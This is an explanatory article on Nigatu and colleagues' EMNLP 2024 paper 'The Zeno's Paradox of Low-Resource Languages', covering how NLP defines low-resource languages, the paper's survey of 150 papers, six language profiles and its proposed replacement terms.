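# "The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages" (Nigatu et al., EMNLP 2024)

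## What "low-resource language" meant before the paper

*The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages* (2024) examines what "low-resource" means in natural language processing (NLP), the field that builds and studies computer systems for handling human language. NLP researchers call a language "low-resource" when language technology serves it poorly or not at all, which is true of most of the world's 7,000 or so languages. Hellina Hailu Nigatu, Atnafu Lambebo Tonja, Benjamin Rosman, Thamar Solorio and Monojit Choudhury, who work in the United States, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates, analysed 150 papers that use the term to find out what their writers thought such languages lacked. They presented the paper at EMNLP, one of the field's main conferences, where it won an award.

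Nigatu came to the subject by trying large language models in Amharic, her native language, and Tigrinya, another Ethiopian language. Some models produced toxic text and others did not cover the languages at all, according to MBZUAI's *Study on the paradox of 'low-resource' languages wins Outstanding Paper Award* (2024), a news item from the university where several of the authors worked.

### Why "resource" usually meant data

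Older, rule-based language programs could run on a grammar that a linguist wrote by hand, but neural networks need a great many examples to learn from. *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion* (Joshi, Santy and colleagues, 2020) puts the requirement at millions of examples for competitive machine translation and around 100,000 for competent question answering.

Some of this has to be labelled data, which is text or speech that people have annotated with the answers a system should learn, such as a sentence's translation or a recording's transcript. Labelled data is expensive. Maxwell and Hughes (2006), in *Frontiers in Linguistic Annotation for Lower-Density Languages*, reported that translation agencies charged about 25 US cents a word, or $25,000 for a modest collection of 100,000 words. They also described a 2003 exercise in which internet users translated 300,000 words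 of Hindi in five days for about two cents a word. This works only for languages with many bilingual readers online.

Unlabelled data is text or speech without annotations, such as a Wikipedia article. It became more useful when researchers began training a single model on raw text in many languages and then teaching it a task with labelled examples in only a few of them. Joshi and colleagues thought this method might narrow the gap for some languages. But it doesn't help languages with almost no text online, and they expected it to make "the 'poor poorer'".

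### Kits, programmes and classes

Steven Krauwer of Utrecht University made an early and much-cited attempt to say what resources a language needs in *The Basic Language Resource Kit (BLARK) as the First Milestone* (2003). In *The Basic Language Resources Kit (BLARK)*, Krauwer (2004) describes the kit as the minimum "needed to do any precompetitive R&D and education at all" for a language. In *Contextualising Levels of Language Resourcedness that affect NLP tasks*, Keet and Khumalo (2023) describe BLARK's scoring method, which lists the tasks of written and spoken language technology, estimates on a ten-point scale how far the data and tools for each one exist, and adds up the results to compare languages. Later writers cited Krauwer for the simpler idea that an under-resourced language lacks the text, speech and lexical resources (dictionaries, word lists) that engineers use to build technology.

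In principle, a kit of this sort sets a fixed threshold, and a language that has everything on the list is no longer low-resource. But three years later, Maxwell and Hughes judged that the list was far more than most languages were likely to have in the near future, and mentioned talk of a cut-down "BLARKette". They guessed that 20 or 30 languages were above the low-resource group and called the boundary inherently vague. They also anticipated much of the 2024 paper's complaint when they noted that the bar was considerably higher than it had been ten years before and that nobody was keeping track of what most languages had.

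Definitions meanwhile grew looser. A survey by Besacier and colleagues describes a low-resourced language as one with "some of (if not all)" these deficits: no stable spelling, little presence on the web, few linguistic experts, and few electronic corpora or dictionaries. Two languages can therefore both qualify without sharing any deficit. Keet and Khumalo trace the survey's wording into hundreds of later papers.

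Funders had their own criteria. Cieri, Maxwell and colleagues (2016), in *Selection Criteria for Low Resource Language Programs*, compared five American programmes that they had advised or supplied with information. LORELEI, run by the defence research agency DARPA, aimed to build tools that could be quickly adapted to whatever language a disaster made urgent. Babel, a speech-search programme, selected for linguistic variety and for places where recordings could be made on schedule. The managers of REFLEX LCTL picked Thai and Urdu because digital text was plentiful, Amazigh and Guarani because it was not, and Hungarian partly because an existing collaboration made it cheaper. A series of language-recognition tests favoured varieties that a machine might confuse, such as Dari and Persian. Nearly all the languages in these programmes were official national or provincial languages, and none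 was classed as threatened, so speakers of dying languages could expect little from US government investment in "low resource languages".

Cieri and colleagues used the term for languages with few technologies and data sets "relative to some measure of their international importance". They also repeated the linguist Harald Hammarström's question of whether "low" means an absolute amount or low compared with some other language. If it is absolute, new data can move a language out of the category permanently, but if it is relative, the language can return to the category just because other languages have gained data.

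Joshi and colleagues, including Choudhury, the last-named author of the 2024 paper, created the most detailed scheme that rests on data alone. It sorts languages into six classes by the number of labelled datasets and the amount of unlabelled text. The researchers counted labelled datasets in two large catalogues, those of the Linguistic Data Consortium and the European Language Resources Association, and measured unlabelled text by counting Wikipedia pages.

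| Class | Name | Data available | Languages | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The Left-Behinds | Virtually no unlabelled or labelled data | 2,191 | Dahalo, Warlpiri |
| 1 | The Scraping-Bys | Some unlabelled data, almost no labelled data | 222 | Cherokee, Greenlandic |
| 2 | The Hopefuls | A small set of labelled data | 19 | Zulu, Irish |
| 3 | The Rising Stars | A strong web presence, too little labelled data | 28 | Indonesian, Hebrew |
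| 4 | The Underdogs | About as much unlabelled data as Class 5, less labelled data | 18 | Russian, Dutch |
| 5 | The Winners | Large amounts of both | 7 | English, Japanese |

Nigatu and colleagues quote the shares of the world's languages in the bottom three classes as 88.38%, 5.49% and 0.36%. A revised version of the classification gives 88.17%, 8.93% and 0.76%, which match the counts in the table. The correction doesn't affect the argument. It matters more that the table's counts add up to 2,485 languages, only about a third of the world's total. Keet and Khumalo estimate that there are roughly 5,000 others, which they call the "not even considered".

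Counting has other weaknesses. Joshi and colleagues count a small dataset the same as a huge one, because hours of speech and pairs of sentences have no common measure. A search also finds only what is searched for by name. Keet and Khumalo point to Mpiemo, a Bantu language that is missing from the scheme although researchers have built a tool that labels its parts of speech. Still, the scheme lets anyone look up a language and see which kind of data it lacks, which earlier usage did not. It also showed that the number of speakers poorly predicts how much data a language has. In one example, the catalogues held 69 items for an official language with 29 million native speakers and 2 for another official language with 18 million.

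### Is missing data the problem?

Some researchers already doubted that the term was worth keeping. In *Endangered Languages are not Low-Resourced!*, Hämäläinen (2021) complained that almost any language except English could be called low-resource, and that the label was sometimes used only to make a mediocre paper look more interesting. Hämäläinen argued that material always exists for languages with millions of speakers, and that researchers should stop complaining and gather it.

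Keet and Khumalo, who work on African languages in South Africa, respond that the difficulties begin with gathering the data. A project may have money for translators but not find enough of them, or the ones it finds may not know the subject. When old books are scanned, text-recognition software tuned for English may turn the isiZulu word *wena* into "wend". Such errors delayed the national corpus of isiZulu until someone built software for South African languages. The apparent shortage of data in these cases was a shortage of trained people and suitable tools.

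Steven Bird, a linguist at Charles Darwin University in Australia, objected to the whole picture in *Local Languages, Third Spaces, and other High-Resource Scenarios* (2022). He argued that researchers imagine a centre of well-supplied languages, with all others arranged around it at distances based on how much they lack, and then describe complex social and political situations "purely in terms of missing data" and propose to supply the data. Bird calls this "poverty-conscious language technology".

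One of Bird's examples comes from the COVID-19 pandemic, when authorities told Aboriginal communities in Arnhem Land, in northern Australia, to wash their hands and stand apart from each other. Yolŋu elders objected that the message bypassed the people with the authority to pass on such knowledge, treated health as a matter of separate individuals rather than families and clans, and made little sense in overcrowded houses. To an NLP researcher, delivering the message looks like a translation task that involves collecting parallel text, training a system and measuring its accuracy, but even a perfect translation would not have fixed these problems.

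The example is persuasive about that case, but it is harder to say how many of the world's languages resemble it, since Bird argues largely from years spent in one community in the region. Bird does not reject all data collection. Bird proposes keeping "low-resource" for languages that are moving toward a standard written form and whose communities want the technology, such as Irish or Zulu, and dropping it for small, mainly oral ones. Bird quotes the researcher Kuhn, who notes that the term otherwise covers both Tamil, with 75 million speakers and a written tradition thousands of years old, and Cree, with 75,000 speakers and few written texts.

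### Achilles and the tortoise

Nigatu and colleagues took their title from a paradox by the Greek philosopher Zeno, in which Achilles races a tortoise that has a head start. By the time Achilles reaches the place where the tortoise began, it has moved on. When he reaches its new place, it has moved again, so it seems he can never catch up.

Suppose the tortoise starts 100 metres ahead and Achilles runs ten times as fast. While he covers the 100 metres it crawls 10, while he covers those 10 it crawls 1, and so on. The distances he has to run are

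100 + 10 + 1 + 0.1 + … = 100 / (1 − 1/10) ≈ 111.1 metres.

There are infinitely many stages, but their sum is finite, and Achilles takes the lead a little past 111 metres. Nigatu and colleagues concede that in reality Achilles can always outrun the tortoise. In their analogy, the high-resource languages are the tortoise, with a head start in research attention, and the low-resource languages are Achilles. They argue that as long as the field tries to bring every other language along the path it has already made for English and a few others, the goal for those languages will keep moving.

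The historical record supports the comparison to a moving goal. Maxwell and Hughes saw the standard rise in the decade before 2006, and it rose again when neural networks made existing datasets look small. The comparison fits less well in other respects. Achilles catches the tortoise because he is faster, and the smaller his advantage, the farther he has to run. If he ran only 1.1 times as fast as the tortoise, he would need to run 1,100 metres to make up the same head start. If he were slower, he would never catch up, and there would be no paradox. Most languages in Class 0 are surely gaining data more slowly than English is, so they are worse off than Zeno's Achilles.

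Some languages, however, have closed much of the gap. Cieri and colleagues describe Mandarin and Standard Arabic as "terribly under-resourced" around 2000 but among the better-resourced languages by 2016, after American programmes had paid for data. Both had state backing and very large numbers of speakers, so they are poor guides to the prospects of Dahalo, but they show that funding can narrow the gap. The gap also measures only relative position, and a working spellchecker remains just as useful to its users when English gets a better chatbot.

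The 2020 classification described a "race" with winners and left-behinds. Four years later, Choudhury and his new co-authors kept the image but used it to criticize the idea that all languages are headed for the same goal, which brings them close to Bird's position.

Nigatu et al. trace four practical difficulties to the vagueness of the term. One is that progress is hard to track, because more web text and more trained linguists both count as progress for "low-resource languages," though neither implies the other. Another is that it is hard to tell what anyone is doing for a particular language, since a "low-resource" project may be recording elders or testing an algorithm that needs little data.

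No one can say when a language stops being low-resource, either. Cieri and colleagues counted Arabic among the well-supplied languages, but eight years later, in the MBZUAI article, Choudhury was still objecting to the habit of lumping Hindi, Arabic and Zulu together as low-resource.

The last difficulty is judging whether a tool meets a need of the language's speakers or exists only because a higher-resource language has one. Machine translation is the obvious example. In another passage that Bird quotes, Kuhn reported that of the Indigenous communities his group had spoken with in Canada, only the Inuit showed much interest in translation between their ancestral language and English or French. The others mostly wanted help learning and using their languages.

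## The survey of 150 papers and the four aspects it found

### Choosing and reading the papers

Nigatu and colleagues first searched the titles and abstracts of papers for "low-resource" or "under-resource". They searched the six ACL Anthology venues that rank highest on Google Scholar; the Anthology is the online archive of NLP's main conferences and journals. They also searched two speech-processing conferences, INTERSPEECH and ICASSP. They found 868 different papers.

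On a first reading, Nigatu et al. found three uses of "low-resource". In 65.04% of the papers it described languages. In 27.27% it described a task or subject area with little labelled data, such as summarising long documents, whatever the language. In 12.27%, researchers simulated scarcity by discarding most of the data for a language that had plenty, then tested how well a method worked on the remainder. Such an experiment is easy to run, but a cut-down German dataset still has the benefit of standard spelling, clean text and good dictionaries, and a language with little data often has none of these.

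The percentages add up to more than 100 because some papers belong to two groups. Mager and colleagues (2020), for instance, tested both simulated and real low-resource languages. Nigatu and colleagues don't say how many papers the percentages are based on. They mention totals of 868, 541 and 150, but none of the three percentages gives a whole number of papers for any of these totals. If the percentages are right, about 35% of the papers had nothing to do with low-resource languages.

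To learn how a language comes to be called low-resource, Nigatu and colleagues kept only papers that studied at least one real low-resource language. They labelled 541 papers by hand to find those that qualified, then drew 150 at random. They don't explain why they stopped at 541. The 150 papers date from 2017 to 2023. An appendix sorts the papers by criterion and names 136 of them, of which 114 are from 2020 to 2022 and five are from before 2020. None of the 136 appeared at INTERSPEECH or ICASSP. The survey is therefore mainly evidence of how people used the term in the ACL Anthology over three years.

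For each paper, Nigatu and colleagues noted how the writers defined "low-resource", which languages they studied and what difficulties they linked to that status. They then used inductive thematic analysis, a method that Virginia Braun and Victoria Clarke described for psychologists in 2006. Researchers using this method start with the text. They attach a short label to each relevant passage, such as "few linguists" or "no spellchecker", group related labels, and revise the groups as they read on, until a few themes cover the material. In a deductive analysis, they would instead start with a fixed list of categories, such as the six Joshi classes, and sort the material into it. Nigatu and colleagues worked out their themes in frequent meetings.

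Some papers were easy to label because they defined "low-resource" explicitly. Sierra Martínez and colleagues (2020), for example, writing about the languages of Mexico, state that languages without large amounts of data are called low-resourced. If a paper only cited an earlier work, Nigatu and colleagues used the definition in that work. If a paper gave no definition, they inferred one from the difficulties it mentioned.

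This last rule is the weakest part of the method, because a difficulty that researchers mention isn't necessarily their reason for calling a language low-resource. They may complain that a village has slow internet but call its language low-resource only because there is little text in it. Even quoted definitions can be hard to classify. Nigatu and colleagues quote Lane and Bird (2021) as defining low-resource languages by the text, speech and lexical resources they lack. But the quoted sentence begins "It frames these as", so Lane and Bird seem to be reporting how other people talk, and Bird later argued against talking that way. Although the sentence is about missing data, the appendix lists Lane and Bird's paper under technology and not under data.

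Another reader might have labelled such passages differently. A common check is to have two people label the same passages separately and report how often they agree, but Nigatu and colleagues report no such figure. Many qualitative researchers leave it out because they regard labelling as interpretation. That is reasonable when the aim is to discover which reasons people give, but it is a bigger drawback for a reader who wants to know how many papers give each one.

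### The four aspects

The socio-political aspect covers the money, history and politics that limit how people use and study a language. Two of the surveyed papers are about Bribri, an Indigenous language of Costa Rica. Feldman and Coto-Solano (2020) explain that in many Indigenous communities English and Spanish have displaced the local language in technology and online chat, which leaves less text to collect. Coto-Solano (2022) adds that some communities are willing to provide data but can't afford to. Sierra Martínez and colleagues describe Mexican languages that are absent from schools, government and the media, and connect this absence to the fact that the languages are highly endangered.

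The Bribri papers define "low-resource" by a lack of data, which they attribute to money and politics. Sierra Martínez and colleagues likewise define the term by data and mention politics as background. So of the four aspects that Nigatu and colleagues say definitions "borrow from", the socio-political one is often a cause of the data shortage rather than a separate test for calling a language low-resource.

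The survey defines resources as people (native speakers, linguists and NLP researchers) and access to digital devices and platforms. It classes data as an artifact because people produce it for NLP. Some papers call a language low-resource because it has few speakers, but others use the term for languages that have a great many speakers and lack other things needed for NLP. Melgarejo and colleagues (2022) report that Quechua, which millions of people speak in South America, still lacks what developers need to build high-performance systems. Yimam and colleagues (2020) say that Amharic has received little attention because it lacks well-annotated datasets, computing facilities and expert researchers.

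Access to devices and platforms affects which languages end up in large datasets. Nzeyimana and Niyongabo Rubungo (2022) point out that multilingual models get their data for low-resource languages mainly from Wikipedia, so they often leave out languages with few articles, such as Kinyarwanda, the national language of Rwanda. Feldman and Coto-Solano note that elders are often the source of the material speakers value most, but may have the least access to technology. A project that collects data online will probably miss them.

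Artifacts are things that people produce for or about a language, and the survey divides them into linguistic knowledge, data and technology. Linguistic knowledge includes grammars and other descriptions, but also features of the language itself. Knowles and Littell (2022) give the example of Inuktitut, an Inuit language of northern Canada. It builds long words by adding one ending after another, so a single word can express what takes a whole sentence in English. Programs learn a word from repeated examples, but even in a large Inuktitut corpus many words occur only once or a few times. A program therefore learns less from the same number of lines than it would in English. This is a real obstacle, but it's odd to call it a missing artifact, because the long words are part of the language. Researchers can still build programs that break them into parts.

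Inconsistent spelling has a similar effect. Coto-Solano notes that data may lack a standard spelling, which makes a small dataset even sparser. If writers spell a word three ways, a simple program treats it as three rare words. An agreed spelling would help, if speakers want one.

Papers that refer to data often mean different things by it. Some mean labelled data, some unlabelled text, and others benchmarks, the shared test sets that researchers use to compare systems. Some cite poor quality, because the existing text is full of errors. A few set a cutoff, such as Ramachandran and de Melo (2020), who chose six languages with around 10,000 or fewer verses of text. Saurav and colleagues (2020) write that only some of India's 22 scheduled languages, the ones its constitution lists, have enough resources to train a deep-learning model. Unlike the fixed cutoff in the first paper, this threshold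 rises with the needs of current models, like the tortoise that keeps moving ahead in Zeno's paradox.

Missing technology ranges from basic tools for preparing text to the large pretrained models on which researchers build other systems. Pfeiffer and colleagues (2020) divide their languages partly by whether two multilingual models, mBERT and XLM-R, cover them. They call only some of the languages that neither model covers "truly low-resource", so the label depends on the choices of the models' developers.

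Agency is a community's say in what technology is built for its language and who builds it. The best example comes from Pine and colleagues (2022), who had 24 hours of recordings for their work on synthetic speech in Kanien'kéha (Mohawk). Community members told them it would be inappropriate to use the voices of speakers who had died, which left 3.46 hours of usable speech from one speaker.

Measured by data alone, Kanien'kéha became lower-resource that day, but it did well on agency because the researchers asked the community and did as it wished. The case shows that a language can do better on one aspect while doing worse on another, and that a dataset may be small because people chose to keep it small. It doesn't show that anyone calls a language low-resource because its speakers lack agency.

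The survey's other evidence on this point is mixed. Le Ferrand and colleagues (2022), who worked in an Australian Aboriginal community, argue that tools built without regard to a community's practices are of little use to it, a point plainly about agency. Nigatu and colleagues also quote Pathak and colleagues (2022) on Assamese, a language of north-eastern India whose language technology is at an early stage despite a long literary history. The quoted sentence doesn't mention what Assamese speakers want or who decides. Agency looks more like a question that Nigatu and colleagues raise about the other three aspects than a fourth criterion that researchers already use.

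### How often papers give each reason

The appendix allows a rough count. After removing papers that appear twice in the same list, the totals are:

| Aspect | Subdivision | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Socio-political | (single list) | 3 |
| Resources | Online presence | 7 |
| Resources | Native speakers | 5 |
| Resources | Language experts | 2 |
| Artifacts | Data | 113 |
| Artifacts | Technology | 25 |
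| Artifacts | Linguistic knowledge | 2 |
| Agency | No list | – |

A paper can be in several lists. Coto-Solano's paper on Bribri is in four: socio-political, native speakers, linguistic knowledge and data. Most papers are in only one, and 99 of the 136 are only under data, so most researchers in the sample who called a language low-resource were thinking of data.

The smaller numbers are probably too low. Nigatu and colleagues cite five papers in the main text to illustrate the socio-political aspect, but the appendix's list of three includes only two of them. One of the missing papers, by Mehta and colleagues (2020), is about Gondi, a language of central India, and the main text cites it for the limited use of such languages in the media, government and education. Adding the missing papers doubles the socio-political total to six. The appendix has no list for agency, though the main text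 discusses four papers under that heading. Data still has far more papers than any other aspect after these corrections, but the smaller numbers can't reliably show, for example, that native speakers matter to more researchers than politics does.

Nigatu and colleagues describe their study as qualitative and say they make no quantitative claims. They suggest using automated methods to count definitions in a larger collection and to track how usage changed over time, which 150 papers are too few to show. They do give some percentages, however. The most common complaint about data is a lack of labelled data, at 39.8%. A lack of data available online accounts for 6.9%, and a lack of digitised text for 1.7%. They don't state the total behind these figures.

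Someone training a classifier most obviously lacks labelled examples. But for a language that is mostly spoken, or whose books nobody has scanned, digital text of any kind is the first thing missing. Such languages are far more numerous, yet the low figure for digitised text still suggests that few of the surveyed researchers worked on them.

Swahili and Telugu appear most often in the surveyed papers, in 14 each, and both have tens of millions of speakers. Seven of the 20 most-studied languages are Indian and seven are African. Indo-European is the family with the most languages in the sample, followed by Niger-Congo and Austronesian. The appendix also includes work on Romanian, the official language of a European Union country, and on Austrian German.

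Papers on a single language tend to describe it in more depth. The Gondi paper has a section on the history and politics of the language and its community. Goyal and colleagues, who built a translation benchmark for 101 languages, describe them in one table of each language's code, family, script and amount of data. Data is one of the few things a researcher can compare across a hundred languages, which may partly explain why it dominates the count.

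### Papers in the sample without a low-resource language

The total of 113 for data is somewhat too high. It includes *Multimodal Dialogue Response Generation* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2021), which presents a chatbot that can reply with pictures as well as text. Sun and colleagues call their setting low-resource because conversations that mix the two are hard to collect, given privacy restrictions and the cost of human labour. They trained most of the system on text-only conversations and captioned images, which are plentiful, and then adjusted the whole system with a small number of mixed conversations. The shortage is of a type of conversation, regardless of language. Nigatu and colleagues use this paper as an example of the task category they set aside, but their appendix counts it among papers that explain what a language lacks.

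At least eight other papers under the data aspect have the same problem, and half of them are also about dialogue. *DIONYSUS* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2022) describes a model trained to summarise conversations when few example summaries exist. With ten examples, it outscored a standard model trained on 1,000. *Low-Resource Dialogue Summarization with Domain-Agnostic Multi-Source Pretraining* (2021) covers the same task, using summaries from news and other subject areas. *Few Shot Dialogue State Tracking using Meta-learning* (Dingliwal, Gao and colleagues, 2021) describes a way to adapt chatbots that do jobs such as booking hotels and taxis to new subjects with little data.

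Su, Shu and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Task Pre-Training for Plug-and-Play Task-Oriented Dialogue System*, created their low-resource condition by using 1% to 20% of an existing English dataset, or roughly 80 to 1,600 training samples. Their paper belongs to both groups the survey meant to exclude.

The other four are more varied. *DALE* (2023) presents a way to generate extra training text for legal documents and tests it on 13 legal datasets. *ViT-TTS* (2023) is about synthetic speech that suits the surroundings shown in an image, and its low-resource condition is one, two or five hours of paired recordings and images. In *Incorporating LIWC in Neural Networks to Improve Human Trait and Behavior Analysis* (2022), "low resource" means only a few hundred labelled examples from which to predict people's traits. *Low Resource Style Transfer via Domain Adaptive Meta Learning* (2022) is about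 rewriting text in another style when a subject area has little data. Judging by their titles, four more papers seem to reflect the same mistake, including one by Jundi and colleagues (2023) on argument maps and one by Hua and colleagues (2023) on summarising long dialogues.

Nigatu and colleagues presumably missed these papers when they labelled the 541 by hand. Removing all nine has little effect on the overall picture. Data then accounts for 104 of 127 papers, or 82%, down from 83%. Removing the four doubtful ones as well brings it to 81%. The four aspects don't depend on any of these papers, since the evidence for the aspects comes from papers on Bribri, Amharic, Kanien'kéha and other real cases. The language totals should be unaffected too, because Nigatu and colleagues counted only languages that a paper explicitly calls low-resource. The 39.8% for labelled data is the figure most likely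 to be affected, because nearly all the misplaced papers involve a shortage of training examples.

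## Six language profiles and the case for precise terms

Nigatu and colleagues profile six languages, two from each of the bottom three Joshi classes, to show how much a data class leaves out. The languages in each pair have roughly the same amount of data but often differ in their politics, speakers and technology. The profiles rely on two published scales, one for a language's vitality and one for its digital support.

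### How the scales work

Vitality is how securely people use a language and pass it on to children. The profiles take their vitality labels from Ethnologue, SIL International's catalogue of the world's languages. An institutional language has the backing of institutions beyond the home and community, such as schools or a government. A stable language has no such backing, but all the community's children still learn and use it. A language is endangered when it is no longer the norm for children to learn and use it. It is extinct when nobody uses it and nobody ties an ethnic identity to it.

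Simons, Thomas and White (2022), in *Assessing Digital Language Support on a Global Scale*, sorted 7,829 languages into five levels by the digital tools that exist for them.

| Level | What the language has | Languages | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still | No sign of digital support | 3,996 | Aimaq |
| Emerging | Some digital content, or basics such as keyboards and fonts | 3,304 | Dogri |
| Ascending | Also some spellchecking, software menus in the language or machine translation | 401 | Greenlandic |
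| Vital | Several tools of all these kinds and some speech processing | 95 | Nepali |
| Thriving | All of the above and virtual assistants | 33 | English |

To get these results, they collected lists of supported languages from the websites of 143 tools and grouped the tools into seven categories, from online content to virtual assistants. A language scores 0 to 4 in each category depending on how many tools support it, for a total of 0 to 28. With few exceptions, languages supported in the less common categories are also supported in the more common ones. A language has an even chance of having a spellchecker when it has 3.6 points from other items, and of having a virtual assistant when it has 23.4.

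Simons and colleagues deliberately left population and vitality out of the score. Latin therefore ranks 80th, while Aimaq, with nearly two million speakers, is at the bottom. The scale doesn't measure use, since people may text in an unsupported language or ignore the tools for a supported one. It also misses tools built for a single small language.

### Three pairs of languages

The table gives numbers of speakers where Nigatu and colleagues state them in their text, and ratios where they don't.

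| Language | Joshi class | Speakers | Vitality | Digital support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numma-guhooni (Kenya) | 0 | A quarter as many as Warlpiri | Endangered | Still |
| Warlpiri (Australia) | 0 | Four times as many as Numma-guhooni | Stable | Emerging |
| Cherokee (United States) | 1 | About 2,000 | Endangered | Vital |
| Kalaallisut (Greenland) | 1 | About 50,000 | Institutional | Ascending |
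| isiZulu (South Africa) | 2 | About six times as many as Konkani | Institutional | Vital |
| Konkani (India) | 2 | About a sixth as many as isiZulu | Institutional | Vital |

The 2020 classification lists Numma-guhooni as Dahalo, a name Nigatu and colleagues avoid because there is evidence that it is derogatory. The community's younger generation mostly learns Kiswahili (Swahili) instead of Numma-guhooni. Warlpiri children still learn Warlpiri, and researchers have built Kirrkirr, a program for exploring a Warlpiri dictionary. A recording project could work with Warlpiri families for decades, but it may have only one generation of Numma-guhooni speakers left to record.

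The contrast between Cherokee and Kalaallisut, or Greenlandic, is the most striking of the three, because Cherokee has far fewer speakers but better digital support. Only about 2,000 of the Cherokee Nation's 300,000 people speak Cherokee, and even that figure may be too high. Wikipedia's *Cherokee language* cites a count of about 2,100 speakers in 2019 and a newspaper report from the same year that about eight fluent speakers were dying each month. At that rate, some 1,400 would remain in 2026, yet the Cherokee Nation's *Language Department* page, last updated in August 2026, still gives an estimate of 2,000 first-language speakers. According to the page, several thousand more people have learned some Cherokee through the tribe's programmes, which include an immersion school and a scheme that pairs adult learners with fluent speakers. The department also works to put the language on computers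 and phones.

Nigatu and colleagues conclude that Cherokee and Kalaallisut need different help. Collecting more data from Cherokee's few speakers, or adding the language to a large language model, may do little for it if children don't learn it. They would focus on reviving and preserving it. That priority fits what Ethnologue's *Endangered Languages* describes as the scholarly consensus, that the key sign of an endangered language's safety is whether parents still pass it on. Kalaallisut is the language of instruction in Greenland's schools and has government funding, so Nigatu and colleagues see more reason to expand its digital data.

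The advice is sensible, but the labels exaggerate the digital difference. Simons and colleagues give Greenlandic as their example from the upper end of Ascending, so it was close to the Vital level that Cherokee had reached. The difference in vitality matters much more. Yet in some ways an endangered language needs at least as much data. UNESCO's *Language Vitality and Endangerment* (2003), a report by an expert group for the UN's cultural agency, warns that no one can ever revive an extinct language without adequate documentation. Recording elderly Cherokee speakers may be more urgent than recording Greenlanders, even if the recordings are more useful to learners than to a company training a model.

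An "institutional" language can also be less secure than the term suggests. *10 uddannelser kan gennemføres på grønlandsk alene* (2026), a report in the Greenlandic newspaper Sermitsiaq, cites a government minister's answer that students can complete only ten education programmes in Greenlandic alone. A young person who speaks only Greenlandic therefore has limited options after school, which gives families a practical reason to favour another language.

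isiZulu and Konkani show a weakness in the scales themselves, because the two languages have the same labels for data, vitality and digital support. Both have tools for machine translation and speech. But isiZulu is the most common first language in South Africa, while Konkani is losing speakers, and many of those outside its main province now declare a more dominant language as their own. This difference shows up only in the accompanying description. An official language can keep its institutions for years while families are giving it up.

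Nigatu and colleagues also say that languages differ less from each other in the higher classes. That may be true, but one pair per class can't establish it. Their advice isn't always specific to the profile. For both Numma-guhooni and Konkani, they suggest language-learning apps and translation to and from the dominant local languages. But Konkani already has translation tools, while Numma-guhooni has no digital support and would probably need a keyboard and some text first.

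### From politics to missing data

The profiles also support Nigatu and colleagues' argument that socio-political conditions limit a language's resources, and that fewer speakers and experts produce fewer artifacts. A community with few speakers and little money produces few NLP researchers of its own, so it has less say in what gets built. Politics can also affect artifacts directly, since people write fewer grammars and textbooks for a language that schools don't teach.

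Kenya is the most detailed example. After independence it kept much of Britain's language policy, with English as the official language in formal settings and Kiswahili as the national language. Most of the country's digital and broadcast material is now in those two languages. Numma-guhooni speakers have largely assimilated into bigger ethnic groups, and few remain to produce text or recordings in it. The 2010 constitution promised more protection for native languages, but the government didn't provide enough money to deliver it.

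In the United States, federal policies up to 1948 forced Indigenous children to assimilate, and schools punished them for speaking their own languages. In Australia, colonisation destroyed several Indigenous languages. Nigatu and colleagues say that Cherokee and Warlpiri are endangered as a result, although one page earlier they report that Ethnologue rates Warlpiri as stable.

They also say that neither country has an official language. This was true of the United States when they published in 2024, but President Trump signed an order on 1 March 2025 that made English official. Moore (2025), in *Trump signs executive order making English the official language of the U.S*, describes this as the first such designation in the country's history. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Designating English as the Official Language of the United States* (2025), revokes a policy from 2000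 on services for people with limited English, but it doesn't require any agency to change what it offers and doesn't mention Indigenous languages. The statement is now out of date for the United States, but this doesn't weaken the argument, because the government had suppressed Indigenous languages for decades without declaring an official one.

Six cases can show how such a chain might work, but not how often it does. Nigatu and colleagues don't explain why they picked these languages over others in the same classes, and they have no comparison that isolates the effect of a policy. Their best-known pair, Cherokee and Kalaallisut, doesn't fit the simplest version of the chain. Cherokee speakers suffered forced assimilation and are few, yet their language has more digital support than Kalaallisut, which has government backing. The Cherokee Nation's spending can fairly be called a socio-political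 condition too, but if politics can either help or hinder digital support, the chain predicts little until someone specifies which policies and whose money matter. Nigatu and colleagues do acknowledge that the links aren't always linear.

### The suggested terms

"Low-resource" can hide differences like these, so it is better to name the particular shortage. Nigatu and colleagues propose the following terms, most of them from earlier work.

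| Aspect | What the term describes | Suggested terms |
|---|---|---|
| Socio-political | Economic power | Low-affluence |
| Socio-political | Exclusion from mainstream media and government communication for political reasons | Politically-disadvantaged |
| Resources | Native speakers | Six grades, from extinct to safe |
| Resources | Little text or other presence online | Low-web resource |
| Resources | Few linguists or other researchers | Expert-constrained |
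| Artifacts | Writing system | Oral, non-native orthography or native orthography |
| Artifacts | Documentation | Six grades, from undocumented to superlative |
| Artifacts | Data | Joshi classes 0 to 5 |
| Artifacts | Technology | Still to Thriving |
| Agency | – | None |

"Low-affluence" has the most exact definition. Hammarström (2009), in *Unsupervised Learning of Morphology*, introduced it to pick out languages by their speakers' economic power, whether or not anyone had built tools for them. The measure is Gross Language Product (GLP), by analogy with a country's gross national product. For each country, one multiplies the number of native speakers by the country's income per head, then adds up the results:

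GLP = Σ (native speakers in a country × income per head in that country)

Suppose a language has 2 million speakers in a country where income is $5,000 a head and 100,000 in a richer one where it is $40,000. Its GLP is

2,000,000 × $5,000 + 100,000 × $40,000 = $10 billion + $4 billion = $14 billion.

Fewer than 5% of the speakers account for over a quarter of the total. The calculation also assumes that speakers earn their country's average income, and Hammarström suspects that most linguistic minorities earn less. If the 2 million speakers earned half the average, the total would be $9 billion.

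Hammarström counted a language as low-affluence if its GLP was under $100 billion, a cutoff "based on nothing more than its large number of zeroes" and the convenient number of languages above it (44). The results don't always match the ordinary meaning of "affluence". Bengali was above the line because it had 180 million speakers, although their income averaged about $670 a head, while Luxembourgish was below it at more than $90,000 a head. GLP measures the size of a market, which may matter to a company deciding whether to build a product, but it is a poor guide to whether a community can afford to collect its own data.

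Hammarström also offers broader evidence than the six profiles do for part of the causal chain. He found published programs that analyse word structure for 80 low-affluence languages. On every continent, the languages with such programs had a higher average GLP than the continent's languages as a whole. This suggests that money helps to produce artifacts, though his search was most systematic for the 100 most affluent of the low-affluence languages, and he could easily have missed programs for poorer ones. One exception was Cayuga, an Indigenous language of North America with a GLP of under $3 million, which had a program because someone happened to take an interest in it. Hausa and Igbo, two large Nigerian languages, were also exceptions, as he found no program for either.

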